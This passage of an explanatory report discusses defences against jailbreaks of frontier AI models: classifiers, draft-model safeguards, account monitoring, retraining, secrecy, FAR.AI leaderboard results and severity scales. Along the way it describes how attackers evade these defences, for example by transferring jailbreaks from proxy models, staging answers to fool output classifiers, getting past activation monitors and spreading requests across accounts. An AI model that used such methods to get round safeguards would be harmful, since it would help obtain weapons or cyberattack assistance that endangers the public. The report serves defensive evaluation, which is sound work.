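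Holding back each piece of the answer until the classifier has checked it delays every user, but releasing it immediately gives the attacker a fragment of each harmful answer. Repeated checks also cause more false alarms. If a classifier checks each harmless answer 20 times, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of stopping the answer, it will stop about 2% of them. The true rate would be lower, because checks on the same answer tend to give the same result, but the developer may still need a more lenient threshold for each check.

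Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and its internal activations. An attacker may get the model to disguise its visible answer, but the reasoning can still show that the model is complying with a harmful request. Developers don't need to train the reasoning to follow users' instructions about style, so it may be harder for an attacker to control. Outsiders can't see either signal, so they can't practise against the monitors that read them. However, McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers got around activation monitors.

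### Small models as an early warning

Transfer can also help the defender. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a small one, the developer can test each request on the small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

Small "draft" models generate several answers to each request. An existing safeguard model then checks the request together with these drafts, and the large model receives the request only if the safeguard classifies it as safe. Unlike an ordinary input classifier, the safeguard has examples of the answers the request tends to produce, and the developer doesn't have to run the large model to get them.

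Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and collected more than four million answers from six small models, which had between 125 million and one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe answers differed clearly between jailbreaks and harmless requests.

| Draft-model safeguard compared with | Reduction in missed jailbreaks (standard deviation) | Effect on waiting time |
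|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 reading only the request | 32.4% (32.9) | 0.59% longer for harmless requests |
| Llama Guard 2 reading the request and the large model's answer | 17.4% (44.7) | 97% shorter with Llama 3 70B |

All three arrangements classified harmless requests correctly 98% of the time. The large standard deviations make the averages less impressive. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 44.7 around an average of 17.4% almost certainly means the drafts did worse than the large model's own answer in some comparisons. The averages against the request-only guard also cover only two attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, although Cai and colleagues used a third, PAIR, in their transfer tests.

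This safeguard targets the generality that a transferred attack needs, since a jailbreak that works on an unfamiliar model will probably work on a draft model too. But Cai and colleagues generated their jailbreaks against the large models, not against the safeguard that reads the drafts. A staged attack also tries to fool that safeguard by having the model repeat a text in its answer. A very small draft model might fail to repeat the text, which would expose the harmful draft, or it might repeat it and mislead the safeguard. An attacker who knew about the drafts could also look for jailbreaks that only a large model can follow.

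### Monitoring accounts

A direct search like Davies and colleagues' makes hundreds of thousands of queries, which gives account monitoring plenty to detect. A transferred attack may need only a few dozen requests, or fewer with a good proxy. Counting classifier flags also records only failed attempts, because the classifier doesn't flag a successful jailbreak, so a transferred attack that worked the first time would leave no flags.

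Most attacks on strong systems need more tries than that. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the company's safety tests of AI models, reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 7% chance of succeeding at least once on Astra and a 25% chance on Gemini. With forty attempts, the chances would rise to 43% and 90%. A developer who suspends an account after five failures therefore gains much more protection than one who waits for forty.

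To detect successful jailbreaks, the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the classifier they evaded. One such check is Anthropic's self-assessment layer, which flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 1% of harmless ones. An outsider can't reproduce it on a proxy, because the assessor is Claude itself. But the 78% excludes any jailbreak that both Claude and the stronger classifier missed, and a jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a request as legitimate might also distort its assessment.

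If harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the layer catches 78% of those. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 78 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms.

Flags are far more informative when the developer looks at whole accounts. If the developer reviews any account with at least three flags in six conversations, an honest user has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a review, while an attacker whose six conversations are all harmful has a 98% chance. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which isn't true for some honest users. A virologist's conversations may all look suspicious for the same reason, so professionals in sensitive fields would face most of the mistaken reviews. Attackers can also spread their requests over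 several accounts to avoid review.

### Retraining after a break

Retraining can stop a transferred attack completely, but only after the developer learns of it. In May 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response as a separate safeguard, alongside offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Even after retraining, the attacker can try again, because the proxy still works and searching it for another attack takes few resources.

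The fix lasts longer when the developer trains against the flaw more broadly. A classifier trained to block one text may still accept others that exploit the same weakness. For instance, Timm and colleagues' new versions of well-known jailbreaks still worked on two of the four leading models in their main comparison.

Improvement in one area does not always extend to others. With an expert's help, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas they tested, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Training against a technique more broadly could avoid this, but it can also block more honest users. For example, Anthropic responded to Amazon's report with a classifier that also flags more routine coding.

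### The case for and against secrecy

Several of these measures depend on secrecy, which security engineers tend to distrust. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, because the design will probably leak and a key is easy to change. A classifier's closest equivalent to a key is its weights, but replacing them means retraining, and every decision on a user's request reveals a little about them.

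Hiding the classifiers' weights still prevents an attacker from having exact copies of them. An attacker with exact copies could privately refine the text until it passed both classifiers, and would need the target only to test the main model. But the PRP attack on GPT-3.5 showed that secrecy alone does not make a classifier safe.

Anyone can test open safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues found that ShieldGemma did worse than the general-purpose model Google built it from, a comparison they could make only because Google had published both. Open safeguards also protect the users of companies that can't build their own and would otherwise often use a weaker safeguard or none.

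But such companies may trust a published safeguard too much. Fortune's *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (2025) warned that OpenAI's tools for making models harder to jailbreak could give users a false sense of security. If many companies adopt the same safeguard, an attacker can also reuse one jailbreak against all of them.

A developer can instead give selected outsiders private access. Anthropic did this with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government teams found blind spots in Anthropic's filters, which the company then improved. They also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak. Private access lets experts test the defences without giving every attacker a copy, but the public has to trust the developer's choice of testers and its account of what they found.

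It also leaves out most independent researchers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Even established organisations find that developers dispute how serious a jailbreak is and decide alone when to fix it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has an interest in better reporting because it tests models for developers, but also has direct experience of the problem.

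Secrecy is most justified for a deployed safeguard's weights and training data, because an attacker could use them to build the closest proxy. It is less justified for test results and the general design, which help an attacker less and which outsiders need in order to judge whether the safeguard works.

### How deployed systems fared in July 2026

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compares the safeguards of leading commercial systems. Timm and colleagues sent the same attacks directly to each developer's system, so the results measure resistance to known techniques rather than transfer from a proxy.

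The attacks drew on 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The attacks had to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives or cyberattacks.

Each attack was first tested on a few requests in each of five areas. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 more. If it again worked on at least half, it was tested on the full set of 72, and those results determined whether it counted as universal.

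| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. All the estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing systems than as prices.

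The automated judges probably undercounted successes. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, but the gap between the two pairs of systems is too wide for this to explain.

Universal jailbreaks may exist even though none of the 1,000 random attacks was one. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so the result is compatible with about 300,000 working ones. However, an attacker would have to find one without losing the account, and the expert found none either.

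Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the same two companies, also withstood every attack. But the researchers tested complete systems from the outside, so they can't say how much each layer contributed.

The results also mean that one developer can achieve only so much alone. If Claude Fable 5 refuses an attacker, the attacker can move on to Grok 4.5. Stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 then protect the public only to the extent that Grok 4.5 is less capable or the attacker gives up.

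### A minimum standard

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, is one attempt to fill this gap.

The standard sets out known jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily found attack of these kinds from reliably obtaining practical help with the most dangerous weapons or with cyberattacks. Developers can choose their own defences, and Timm and colleagues argue that methods already in commercial use are enough. A system that fails is therefore clearly behind its competitors, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

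The first version leaves out attacks that need repeated searching, mainly because of their cost. This excludes most proxy attacks, although cost is less of a problem for them because the expensive search runs on the proxy. Testing the finished text on a commercial system costs no more than testing any other fixed attack. A later version could include a set of attacks developed on open pipelines, which would give the first comparison of how well leading systems resist transferred attacks.

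### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond and whom to warn. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score software flaws.

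These criteria resemble three of the four in a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic had published in July. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The developer can raise the final level but not lower it.

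Under this draft, a jailbreak that works on five companies' systems gets no extra points for breadth, because breadth counts the attacker's tasks, not the AI systems. Its score could even be lower, because Anthropic measures the gain in capability against what attackers can already use. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. This would have been a major gain in December 2021, but it would be none today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, if attackers can already get equivalent help from one poorly defended system, a jailbreak that gets it from a second adds little.

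A score that ignores how many systems a jailbreak affects may be reasonable for a developer deciding how urgently to fix its own system, but it could lead developers to underrate jailbreaks that transfer. If the same text defeats five systems and one of them is retrained, the attacker can still use it against the other four. The developer that discovers the jailbreak would need to warn the other four, and the score gives it no reason to.
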